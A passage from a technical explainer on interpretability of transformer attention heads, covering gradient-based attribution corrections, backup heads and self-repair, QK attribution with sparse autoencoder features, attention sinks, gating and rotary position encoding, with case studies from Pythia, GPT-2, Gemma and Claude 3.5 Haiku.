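In the two-key example, the method uses the true change of −0.9999. Patching every key separately would take a lot of compute. The method can avoid this because changing one key's score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another. The correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

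Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models (a family of open models for research) with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the largest, on a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country, the correction raised the ranks of many important queries and keys that had been ranked far too low. AtP\* also blocks the gradient through each layer in turn, because when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error can hide a real effect. For attention components on this prompt, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction. The researchers evaluated how well the method ranks components, not how well it estimates the size of effects, and they used only a few sets of prompts.

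### Averaged gradients and joint changes

Another remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the slopes at several points between the two runs instead of using only the slope at the starting point. In the two-key example, ten equal steps from a score of 10 to a score of −10 give an estimated change of −1.002, very close to the true change. Cheng and colleagues use ten steps in their study of steering. However, researchers usually take the steps at the model's input or in an early layer, so a later head's scores may not change in equal steps and the estimate can be less accurate.

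A different error arises when a head attends to several tokens that carry the same information. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a head with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are suppressed. They call this attention self-repair.

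They show that the gradient with respect to a score $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \ne j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the output logit and $g_k$ is its gradient with respect to the weight $A_k$. In the case of scores 10 and 0, the gradient is tiny because the other weight $A_k$ is tiny. In the case of duplicate tokens, it vanishes because $g_j = g_k$. Recomputing the softmax after changing one key doesn't help with duplicates, since the true effect of that change is zero as well.

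Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), estimates what would happen if several scores changed together. On the backward pass, it divides the scores by a temperature of 2 before applying the softmax, which evens out the weights. With scores of 6, 6 and 0, for example, the third token's weight rises from about 0.001 to 0.024. This larger weight keeps the gradient for the duplicates from nearly vanishing.

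GIM also treats the normalisation factor as constant and halves gradients at products such as query times key. It halves them because one input often feeds both factors. Suppose an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, for a score of 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient-based estimate is 360, because it includes the full drop once through the query and again through the key. Halving is a crude fix, as Edin and colleagues acknowledge, because a component may affect the query much more than the key.

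GIM scored 2.13 on average on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well the circuits a method finds preserve the model's performance. The best version of integrated gradients scored 1.56, and plain attribution patching scored 0.93. On a second metric, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. The softmax change may not be the main reason for GIM's success. In a related test on input tokens, removing it often made little difference, while removing either of GIM's other two changes usually did more damage. For example, on yes-or-no questions with a small Llama model, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.68 without the softmax change, and to 0.36 when normalisation was no longer held constant.

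Whether to measure joint effects depends on the question. If a real change would affect only one of two duplicate tokens, its effect is close to zero. GIM assumes all the interacting scores change together, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive.

### When other components compensate

Even exact patching can make an important head look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, took over much of the copying. Four of these heads already behaved much like name movers before the removal. Others attended equally to both names, or mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues didn't find out how these heads take over.

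Part of the compensation comes from heads that stop lowering the correct name's logit. One of the negative name movers lowers the logits of names in the intact model, but raised the correct name's lead after the name movers were removed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains that this head suppresses a token if earlier components predict it and it already appears in the context, so without the name movers the head has less to suppress. The paper attributes 39% of the compensation in a narrow task to this mechanism.

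Compensation also occurs in other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. When they removed middle layers, later attention layers and MLPs together made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

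Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads on ordinary text. They measure self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varies greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improves the prediction. Possibly 30% of the repair involves no other head or MLP. It occurs because removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream vector, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

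Backup heads complicate tests of where a head attends. Path patching into a head's query freezes the other heads while it computes the new query, then lets everything after the receiving head recompute. If the patch diverts a name mover head's attention from "Mary", a backup head can still supply "Mary", and the measured effect will be too small. It helps to record the head's attention pattern and direct contribution as well as the final output, and to patch groups of heads together.

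Wang and colleagues checked for missing heads by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, each removal should affect both equally. On its own, the circuit achieved 87% of the model's lead, and it also did well when they removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some that left the circuit's lead and the model's differing by as much as 3.09, compared with an original lead of 3.56.

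## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Patching can show that an earlier head changes a later head's query, as the S-inhibition heads do in the indirect object task, but it cannot show which property in the query matched which property in the key. QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues introduced in 2025, identifies these properties for one attention score at a time. It writes the residual stream vector at each of the two positions as a sum of features. Because the score is bilinear in these vectors, it splits into a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature.

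### The method

Choose a prompt, a head, a query position $i$ and a key position $j$. Then:

1. Run the model and record the stream vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ that the head reads.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to write each vector as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error (whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct).
3. Multiply the two sums out through the head's query-key matrix.
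4. Sort the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

In symbols, step 2 gives

$$x_i = \sum_p a_p\, d_p + b + \varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad x_j = \sum_q a'_q\, d_q + b + \varepsilon_j$$

where $d_p$ is the direction of feature $p$, $a_p$ and $a'_q$ are activations at the query and key positions, $b$ is the bias and $\varepsilon$ the error. Step 3 gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big[\sum_{p,q} a_p a'_q\, d_p^\top W_{QK}\, d_q + \sum_p a_p\, d_p^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_q a'_q\, b^\top W_{QK}\, d_q + b^\top W_{QK}\, b + E_{ij}\Big]$$

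where $E_{ij}$ collects every term that contains an error.

In the earlier induction example, the query is at the second "cat" and the key is at "sat". We assume two features are active at each position, with their activations shown in brackets, and ignore bias and error for now. The weights link the four pairs with strengths 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, after division by $\sqrt{d_h}$.

| | Key: preceded by "cat" (3) | Key: verb (1) | Total |
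|---|---|---|---|
| Query: current token is "cat" (2) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Query: noun (1) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |

The four terms add up to the score of 4, and the match on "cat" contributes three quarters of it. The totals help find the features that matter most overall, but a feature that adds 3 through one partner and subtracts 3 through another has a total of zero.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already split scores this way in GPT-2 small. In a text that mentions "WebM" twice, an induction head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". The largest terms in that attention score paired a "Web" feature on the query side with a "preceded by Web" feature on the key side. The paper traced the key-side features mainly to a previous-token head in layer 2, as the two-head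 account of induction predicts.

On the indirect object task, Ge and colleagues found a difference that an analysis of heads alone had missed. The model uses the same heads whether the sentence begins "John and Mary" or "Mary and John", and the right answer is "Mary" in both cases. But when the sentence begins "John and Mary", the name mover heads attend to "Mary" through a feature for a name that follows "and". When it begins "Mary and John", they do so through a feature for whoever the text is likely to be about. Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous. Experiments by Kissane and colleagues on this task support the part about "and".

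### Normalisation, bias and error

Since normalisation isn't linear, Kamath and colleagues pass the feature directions through a linearised version of it. *DifFRACT* describes one version, which recomputes the mean (a linear operation) and holds the denominator at its value on the input. The terms still add up to the score, but they no longer show how it would respond to a large change in the stream vectors. If both vectors doubled in length, the real score would stay about the same, while the linearised one would quadruple.

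The query-side bias is the same on every prompt, so a term that pairs it with a key-side feature makes the head favour tokens with that feature whatever the current token is. Kamath and colleagues found signs of such a standing preference for names in some induction heads. Ge and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that attends to square brackets regardless of the current token, mainly because of a bias.

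The reverse pairing, of a query-side feature with the key-side bias, explains much less. Apart from differences in normalisation and position, it adds the same amount to every key's score, and the softmax cancels anything that all keys share. Such a term can therefore rank first without explaining why the head attended to one token rather than another.

The error terms are part of the score but have no description. Suppose the true score in the example were 10 and the four feature pairs were unchanged. The match on "cat" would still be at the top of the list, but the four pairs would account for only 4 of the 10 points, and the main reason for the attention might not be on the list. Errors at the two positions also compound. If the features account for 80% of what matters to the head at each position, the feature pairs account for only about 64% of the score. This can happen even when the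 overall reconstruction is good, because the autoencoder is trained to be accurate on the whole stream, while the head reads only a small part of it.

### Finding the head to explain

A model has far too many heads and pairs of positions to examine them all. Kamath and colleagues use an attribution graph to choose among them. An edge between SAE features in adjacent layers has three parts, which pass through attention, through the MLP, and through the residual stream unchanged. The attention part is a sum over heads, and each head's term is its head loading:

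$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\, A^h_{ij}\; d_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_s$$

Here the source feature $s$ is at the key position $j$ and the target feature $t$ is at the query position $i$. The loading is large only if the head attends from $i$ to $j$ and its OV circuit maps the source's direction to one similar to the target's. For example, if the activations are 2 and 3, a head with an attention weight of 0.8 and an OV match of 0.5 has a loading of 2.4. A second head with an OV match of 1 but an attention weight of only 0.05 has a loading of 0.3. A researcher would then examine the first head's attention score.

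Head loadings take the attention weight as given, and QK attribution explains the score behind it. To test an explanation, Kamath and colleagues scale the feature only inside the QK circuits of the chosen heads. This leaves the features those heads copy unchanged, so any effect on the output must come from a change in where the heads attend. In the closest earlier work, researchers took their list of important heads from a manual analysis of the indirect object task.

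The loading formula works because the two features are one layer apart. Over $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, there are $(H+1)^L$ paths, or about 370,000 for five layers of 12 heads. Cross-layer transcoders don't avoid this growth. Kamath and colleagues think a search algorithm might pick out the important paths, but for now they make sure that no path passes through more than one head.

### Three ways to limit a path to one head

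The first, described in *Progress on Attention* by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, is a multi-token transcoder, which substitutes for an attention layer. An encoder computes feature activations at the key position, an attention operation moves them to later positions, and a decoder writes the result there. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a fixed weighted mix of the patterns of the layer's real heads, so a researcher can see which heads carry the feature. The transcoder takes the heads' patterns from the original model, so it can't explain them.

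Another option is to train an SAE on the output of each attention layer and add its features to a transcoder graph. These SAEs are easier to train than multi-token transcoders because they can learn from one position at a time. However, the heads that produce a feature vary from prompt to prompt. Jermyn and colleagues found the resulting graphs less helpful than expected, because the new features often resembled those already in the graph or were easy to guess from it. According to Kamath and colleagues, earlier work on such SAEs included a partial QK analysis, which examined how the features that one head copies match key-side features in a later head.

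As a third option, Kamath and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, because the other two methods accumulate error from layer to layer until error nodes dominate the attributions. Ge and colleagues' decomposition shows how such errors can accumulate, since it writes the stream as the features of every earlier component plus an error for each. By the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, it has 11 errors (one for the embedding, five for attention layers and five for MLPs), while an SAE trained on the stream itself has one.

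The drawback is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders. Each edge is therefore based on a derivative, which is accurate for small changes on one prompt but may not hold for large changes or other prompts.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how well derivatives predict the effect of removing a feature in small Pythia models. Most of the SAEs in the study keep only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring features at each position. In 74% to 89% of cases, removing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE kept, and an ordinary attribution graph misses every feature that enters or leaves this set. For one pair of layers, the median error in the predicted change was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Choosing the top features again after applying the derivatives reduced the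 error to 0.121, so most of it came from keeping the selection fixed, and much less came from the curvature of the MLP and attention.

However, the corrected predictions were worse at forecasting the model's output on a subject-verb agreement task. The problem also depends on the type of SAE. In an SAE that keeps every feature with a positive score, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. It is therefore hard to say how much Li's result matters for the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

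In 2026, Luger and colleagues instead took their features from a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on many layers at once. Their crosscoder had 10 million features, and their tool computes QK attributions on request for any pair of positions.

### Feature pairs without a prompt

The factor $d_p^\top W_{QK}\, d_q$ depends only on the weights, so one can compute it for every pair of features without running the model. An independent researcher did this for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, leaving out the effect of token position. The dictionary had about 16,000 features, which gives about 268 million pairs for each head.

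Many of the strongest pairs matched a feature with itself. In one head, a feature for legal terms and a feature for structured data each matched itself with a strength of 0.32, while the two pairs matching one feature with the other had strengths of about −0.33 and −0.32. These four entries are nearly equal in size and differ mainly in sign, so they look like a single contrast between two kinds of text. A long table may describe far fewer matching rules than it has entries, because several entries can reflect the same contrast.

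Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used tables of this kind to classify features in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They treated each feature as a token and, for each query feature, applied the softmax across all the key features it could match. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten strongest keys receive more than 95% of this simulated attention. They called a feature a key hub if it receives, on average, more than 25% of the simulated attention from its ten strongest queries. They found both kinds at every depth, and each feature tended to have such a role in only a few heads.

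Liu and Deng then tested the classification on real text. They removed each flagged feature on the prompt where it was most active, and compared the result with removing a comparison feature that was active at the same position and had a direction vector of about the same length. For query specialists, the median effect on the flagged head's attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large as for the comparison feature, depending on the model and layer. For key hubs, it was 9 to 37 times as large. These are large effects, but they are on attention in the next layer, not on the model's answers.

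In most layers of the Gemma models, features tied to a coherent group of words contributed less to attention than other features. In the early layers of Llama, they contributed more. A researcher who studies only these word-related features could therefore miss many of the features that direct attention.

Tables made from weights also include pairs of features that never occur together. Luger and colleagues describe a head in which a query-side feature for multiple-choice questions is never active at the same time as a key-side feature for sentiment, so a large entry for that pair would have no effect on real text. The tables also have no prompt from which to calculate the normalisation factor, so Liu and Deng have to normalise each feature separately.

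### What the ranking depends on

The ranking depends on the dictionary as well as the head. Suppose a larger dictionary split each of the two features that matched on "cat" into three equal parts. The single term of 3.0 would become nine terms of 0.33, and the noun-verb pair, at 0.5, would move to the top of the list even though the head had not changed. Grouping similar features helps, but someone has to decide which ones belong together.

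Li found a related problem with attribution graphs. When Li transferred a graph between SAEs that differed only in their random initialization, much of it was lost if each SAE kept only its own selected features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a method that needs no trained dictionary. Other researchers have trained sparse masks on feature pairs to reduce the number of terms.

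If 100 features are active at each position, a single score splits into 10,404 terms, including those from the bias and error on each side. Kamath and colleagues found several independent matches contributing to the same score, and they call even that description a dramatic oversimplification.

A list of terms for one example also doesn't provide a rule for others. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

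QK attribution also explains an attention score, not the attention weight, which depends on the scores of all the keys. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for any key, including negative terms that lower its score. But they have to search by hand for the terms that kept the head from attending elsewhere.

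## How competition and position shape the pattern

A score of 10 can give a token nearly all of a head's attention or almost none, depending on the scores of the other tokens. To see what matters, divide one weight by another. The softmax total is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ik}}} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

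The attention pattern depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every key's score doesn't change it. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding one vector $c$ to all of a head's keys adds the same amount, $q_i^\top c$, to every score for query $i$, so the attention weights stay the same. Adding a vector to the query changes the weights, because it favours keys that point in the vector's direction.

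### Ranking the terms behind a weight

Suppose three terms make up a head's scores for three keys, and we want to know why the first key won.

| Term | First key | Second key | Third key | First key minus weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature with key-side bias | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Match on the current word | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Preference for nouns | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Score | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.30 |
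| Weight | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | |

Ranked by raw size, as in QK attribution, the bias term comes first, with 6 of the first key's 10 points. But it gives the other keys 6 points too, and without it the weights would be identical. The last column corrects for this by subtracting each term's average over the keys, weighted by attention. The correction comes from the derivative of the softmax. If term $t$ adds $c_{tk}$ to the score of key $k$, then strengthening the term slightly changes the weight on key $j$ at the rate

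$$A_{ij}\Big(c_{tj} - \sum_k A_{ik}\, c_{tk}\Big)$$

The match on the current word now comes first, as it should. The preference for nouns becomes negative because it raises the second key's score more than the first's, which reduces the attention the first key receives.

The corrected numbers are small because the first key already has most of the weight, so the average is close to that key's own value. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) address this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their ACC++ method uses integrated gradients along a path from all scores at zero to their real values. At the start of the path, where the three weights are equal, the match term is 2 and the other two terms are 0.

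One can also explain the difference between two scores instead of a single score. In the table, the first key scores 2 points higher than the second because the match adds 3 and the preference for nouns subtracts 1. This split is exact, but it depends on which key one chooses to compare against. McDougall and colleagues used this method to study why the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small attends to the correct name rather than the repeated one in the indirect object task. They traced the difference to the output of the name mover heads.

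### Inhibition and priority

A token can also receive the most attention because something lowers the other tokens' scores. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a" seems to work this way. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that describe five cities, one of which is foreign, as "all cities in" some country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

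Luger and colleagues then compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the average of each. The cosine similarity was −0.47 on average between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. So the head favours the foreign city by lowering the scores of the other four, since it has no particular match with the foreign city itself. If those four scores each fall by 2 and nothing else differs, the foreign city's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.65 while its own score stays the same. Analyzing only the country's pairing with the foreign city would reveal little of this, because the terms responsible are negative and belong to the other four pairs. On ordinary text the head's behaviour was less clear-cut, and the researchers think they have found only part of what it does with places.

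Competition also lets a head follow a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by scoring A's keys higher than B's. Say A scores 8, B scores 4 and twenty other tokens score 0. With A in the text, A gets a weight of 0.98 and B gets 0.02. Without A, B gets 0.73. B's score is 4 in both cases and comes from the same feature pairs, so a list of those pairs can't show that B is a fallback. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads use such rules, because they have so far studied one query-key pair at a time.

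### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when nothing else matches, many heads attend to the first token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. Liu and Deng point out that keys compete for each query's attention but queries don't compete for a key, which is why one token can collect this much. Models are also hard to run without this concentration of attention, known as an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that when the researchers who named the phenomenon dropped the first few tokens from a model's memory during long texts, its output collapsed.

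Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how the smallest GPT-2 builds its sink. GPT-2 adds a learned bias to every query and key, so a score (before division by $\sqrt{d_h}$) has four parts:

$$(W_Q x_i)^\top W_K x_j \;+\; (W_Q x_i)^\top b_K \;+\; b_Q^\top W_K x_j \;+\; b_Q^\top b_K$$

The second and fourth parts are the same for every key, so they cancel. The first part compares the query and key tokens, and the third favors certain keys regardless of the query. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the third part is far larger at the first position than at any other.

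Later tokens attend to the first position because of the position itself, not the token there. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for the first position into a signal with three coordinates that are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In almost all layers, the query bias responds most strongly to these same coordinates. To test this explanation, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one thing at a time and measured how much later tokens attended to the first position, averaged over layers 4 to 11.

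| Change | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's embedding | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the raw vectors for positions 1 and 2 in the first MLP's output | 0.557 |
| Swap the MLP-processed versions instead | 0.035 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
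| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Position matters more than the query bias, since nearly half the sink survives without the bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that something else also contributes, but they haven't identified it. This circuit isn't universal, because other models have sinks without query biases, without MLPs or without any position encoding.

### Why sinks form

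One explanation for attention sinks is that softmax attention needs them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) shows this for an artificial task in which the model must output the average of the past tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that gets the error close to zero must put almost all its attention on one fixed token whenever the trigger is absent. Models with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, learned the task equally well without a sink. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position without a trigger. It doesn't explain why nearly half of a real model's attention goes to one token.

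*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces attention sinks to the architecture. A few early feed-forward blocks give certain tokens extreme activations. Normalisation then makes these tokens look almost the same on every prompt, so their keys barely vary. A head develops a sink when its queries align with those keys. This explains how a model forms a sink more than why training favours one, and it is compatible with the necessity proof. GPT-2's three large coordinates appear to be an example of this mechanism.

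A third account is that sinks keep the tokens' vectors from growing too alike, as they would in a deep model if every head mixed information between positions in every layer. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) cites a proof that sinks prevent this by working as switches. For this to work, the sink must contribute almost nothing when a head attends to it, which an attention plot can't show. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) therefore also requires a condition on the size of the sink's value vector, and tests the idea by intervention. However, according to *BOS Summary* (2026), recent work on vision-language models argues that the sink carries global information that shapes the output.

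Softmax may not fully explain first-token sinks either. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports one in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries a running summary forward instead of computing softmax attention. The result depends on an attention-like matrix derived from the model's equations and on an adapted measure of sinks. Earlier work on Mamba models, cited by Ran-Milo and colleagues, found little or no sink.

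### What gated attention changes

If a head uses the sink to do nothing, giving it another way to do nothing should remove the sink. Qiu and colleagues multiply the head's averaged value by a gate computed from the current token:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With the gate, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and from 83% to 4% in the layer with the strong sink. This supports the view that sinks mostly let a head output almost nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 uses such a gate in the quarter of its layers that have full attention.

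Gates make attention plots cleaner, but they also need explaining themselves. The weights still sum to one, so a plot can show strong attention to a token whose content the gate then blocks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also notes that the gate scales each dimension of the output separately. The path from value to output becomes $W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(g_i)\,W_V$, where $g_i$ is the gate, so what the head copies depends on the query position too. With a gate, the head that learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" could let through a different part of the same value after "in" than after "at".

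Another remedy adds a learned constant $e^b$ to the softmax denominator, as if there were one more key with score $b$ and nothing to copy. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this equals ordinary softmax attention times a gate:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^b + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}} = A_{ij}\;\sigma\Big(\log \sum_m e^{s_{im}} - b\Big)$$

In such a model, a term that adds the same amount to every key no longer cancels. With $b = 4$ and scores of 4, 2 and 0, the real tokens together receive 0.54 of the attention. Adding 6 to all three scores raises their share to 0.998. The three tokens' weights relative to each other stay the same, but the bias term that had no effect in the first table now changes how much the head writes.

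Ran-Milo and colleagues warn that if designers remove one route to a sink, training may rebuild the sink from other parts. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) offers some support. Its developers tried a learned constant of this type, which absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. They left the constant out of the final model.

### Rotary position encoding

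GPT-2 puts position into the residual stream, where an analysis can treat it like any other feature. Many later models, including Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which acts inside the head. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each plane has its own speed, or frequency. Writing $R_i$ for all the rotations at position $i$, the score becomes

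$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The query and key rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens, so each distance has its own matrix in place of the fixed $W_{QK}$.

In a single plane, the contribution to the score is

$$\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\big(\varphi - (i-j)\,\theta\big)$$

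where $\varphi$ is the angle from query to key before rotation and $\theta$ is the rotation per token. Take a query feature and a key feature that line up perfectly ($\varphi = 0$) and have length 1. At one radian per token, they contribute 0.54 when the key is one token back and −0.99 when it is three tokens back. At a thousandth of a radian, they still contribute 0.995 at a hundred tokens back. The same two features can therefore attract or repel depending on how far apart they are, so a table of feature pairs that ignores distance can get even the sign wrong.

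Rotation also changes which terms cancel. A bias that all keys share adds $q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, b_K$ to the score, and this now varies with $j$. In GPT-2 the same bias has no effect on the pattern, whereas in a rotary model it can make a head prefer a particular distance. (A vector added to the keys after the rotation still cancels.)

Kamath and colleagues described QK attribution for attention without rotation and left position for later work. In their "Aunt Sally" example, the previous-token step pairs a feature for first names with a feature for titles that come before names. If a text contained several aunts and uncles, these features wouldn't explain why "Sally" attends to the title right before it.

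Franco and colleagues fold the rotation into the token vectors. They map each vector into the head's query or key space, rotate it there, and map it back:

$$\tilde{x}_i = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q\, x_i \qquad\qquad \tilde{x}_j = W_K^{+} R_j W_K\, x_j$$

where $^+$ marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. The original $W_{QK}$ applied to these new vectors gives the correct score, so a researcher can analyse one matrix per head instead of one per distance. Query and key biases can go into the vectors in a similar way. The method requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to use all their available dimensions, and Franco and colleagues checked that they do in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. It moves the dependence on position without removing it, because the same feature now has a different direction at each position. The alternative is to keep the distance in the weights and give each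 component of them its own dependence on it.

### Heads that attend by position and heads that attend by content

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) test whether a head is acting positionally or symbolically by shuffling the earlier tokens. The head is acting positionally if the scores stay where they were, and symbolically if they move with the tokens. They prove that a head can do both at once only if it gives every earlier token the same score.

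They applied a version of the test to Gemma 2 2B, using a prompt with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red" and a question about one of the people. Heads in early layers tended to be positional, and heads in late layers tended to be symbolic. Symbolic behaviour was associated with slow rotations and positional behaviour with fairly fast ones, while the very fastest rotations gave nearly uniform attention. Each score describes a head on a single prompt, and the scores shifted as the question moved from the first person in the list to the last.

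In the cosine formula, a plane contributes most at a distance of $\varphi/\theta$ tokens, so a head can favour the previous token by setting $\varphi = \theta$. How strongly it does so depends on the speed $\theta$. At one radian per token, the contribution drops from 1 at the previous token to 0.54 at the one before it. At a thousandth of a radian, the two are almost equal and the head can't separate them. But fast rotations soon repeat. At one radian per token, a key seven tokens back contributes 0.96, nearly as much as the previous token, so a head has to combine several speeds to avoid confusing them. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) finds that, as expected, heads that attend more to the previous token tend to have more rotary content that depends on direction as well as distance. The correlations are between 0.42 and 0.53 in two Pythia models and a Llama model.

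Those are correlations, but Urrutia and colleagues also controlled the speed directly by training one-layer models with a single head and a single rotation speed. Models with slow rotations didn't learn to fetch the symbol at a given position, and models with fast rotations didn't learn to find a given symbol. Neither type could reliably find the *latest* occurrence of a repeated symbol, which takes both abilities. A head with two speeds, one of them zero, could do it as long as the other wasn't too fast.

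In the follow-up *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on two puzzles. In one, each number gives how many places to jump back, and in the other, each letter identifies the earlier letter to jump to. The models reached full accuracy only after their heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. They solved the letter puzzle with symbolic heads alone. For the number puzzle, they used positional heads to make the jumps and symbolic heads to keep the answer in place through later layers.

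The positional heads worked much like a shared key bias under rotation. Their keys all pointed in nearly the same direction, and each query's angle encoded how far back to look. Attending by position gets harder as texts grow, because the head needs a rotation slow enough not to repeat within the text but fast enough to separate neighbouring tokens. Both the trained models and the existing language models that Urrutia and colleagues tested solved the letter puzzle on much longer inputs than the number puzzle.

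## Four attention choices traced to their causes

Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to explain four of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers: a repeated name, a multiple-choice letter, an antonym, and a judgement of whether a statement is true. In each case they also scaled some of the features behind the attention scores to see whether the answer changed. They chose the prompts by hand, describe the cases as first attempts, and report no success rate over a wider set of prompts. The cases are therefore better evidence of how attention can work in one model than of how it usually works.

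### Repeating "Sally"

The first prompt is the earlier induction example, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The open question was why heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally".

The mechanism starts at "Sally". Many edges run there from the first "Aunt", and most of them turn an "Aunt" feature into a feature for "the last token was Aunt". A few heads carry nearly all the strong edges. Their scores come mostly from the match between first names and titles mentioned above, so these heads respond to content as well as position, unlike a simple previous-token head, which responds only to position.

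The later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" because they favour names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only inside the QK circuits of heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. As they scaled the features down and into negative values, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

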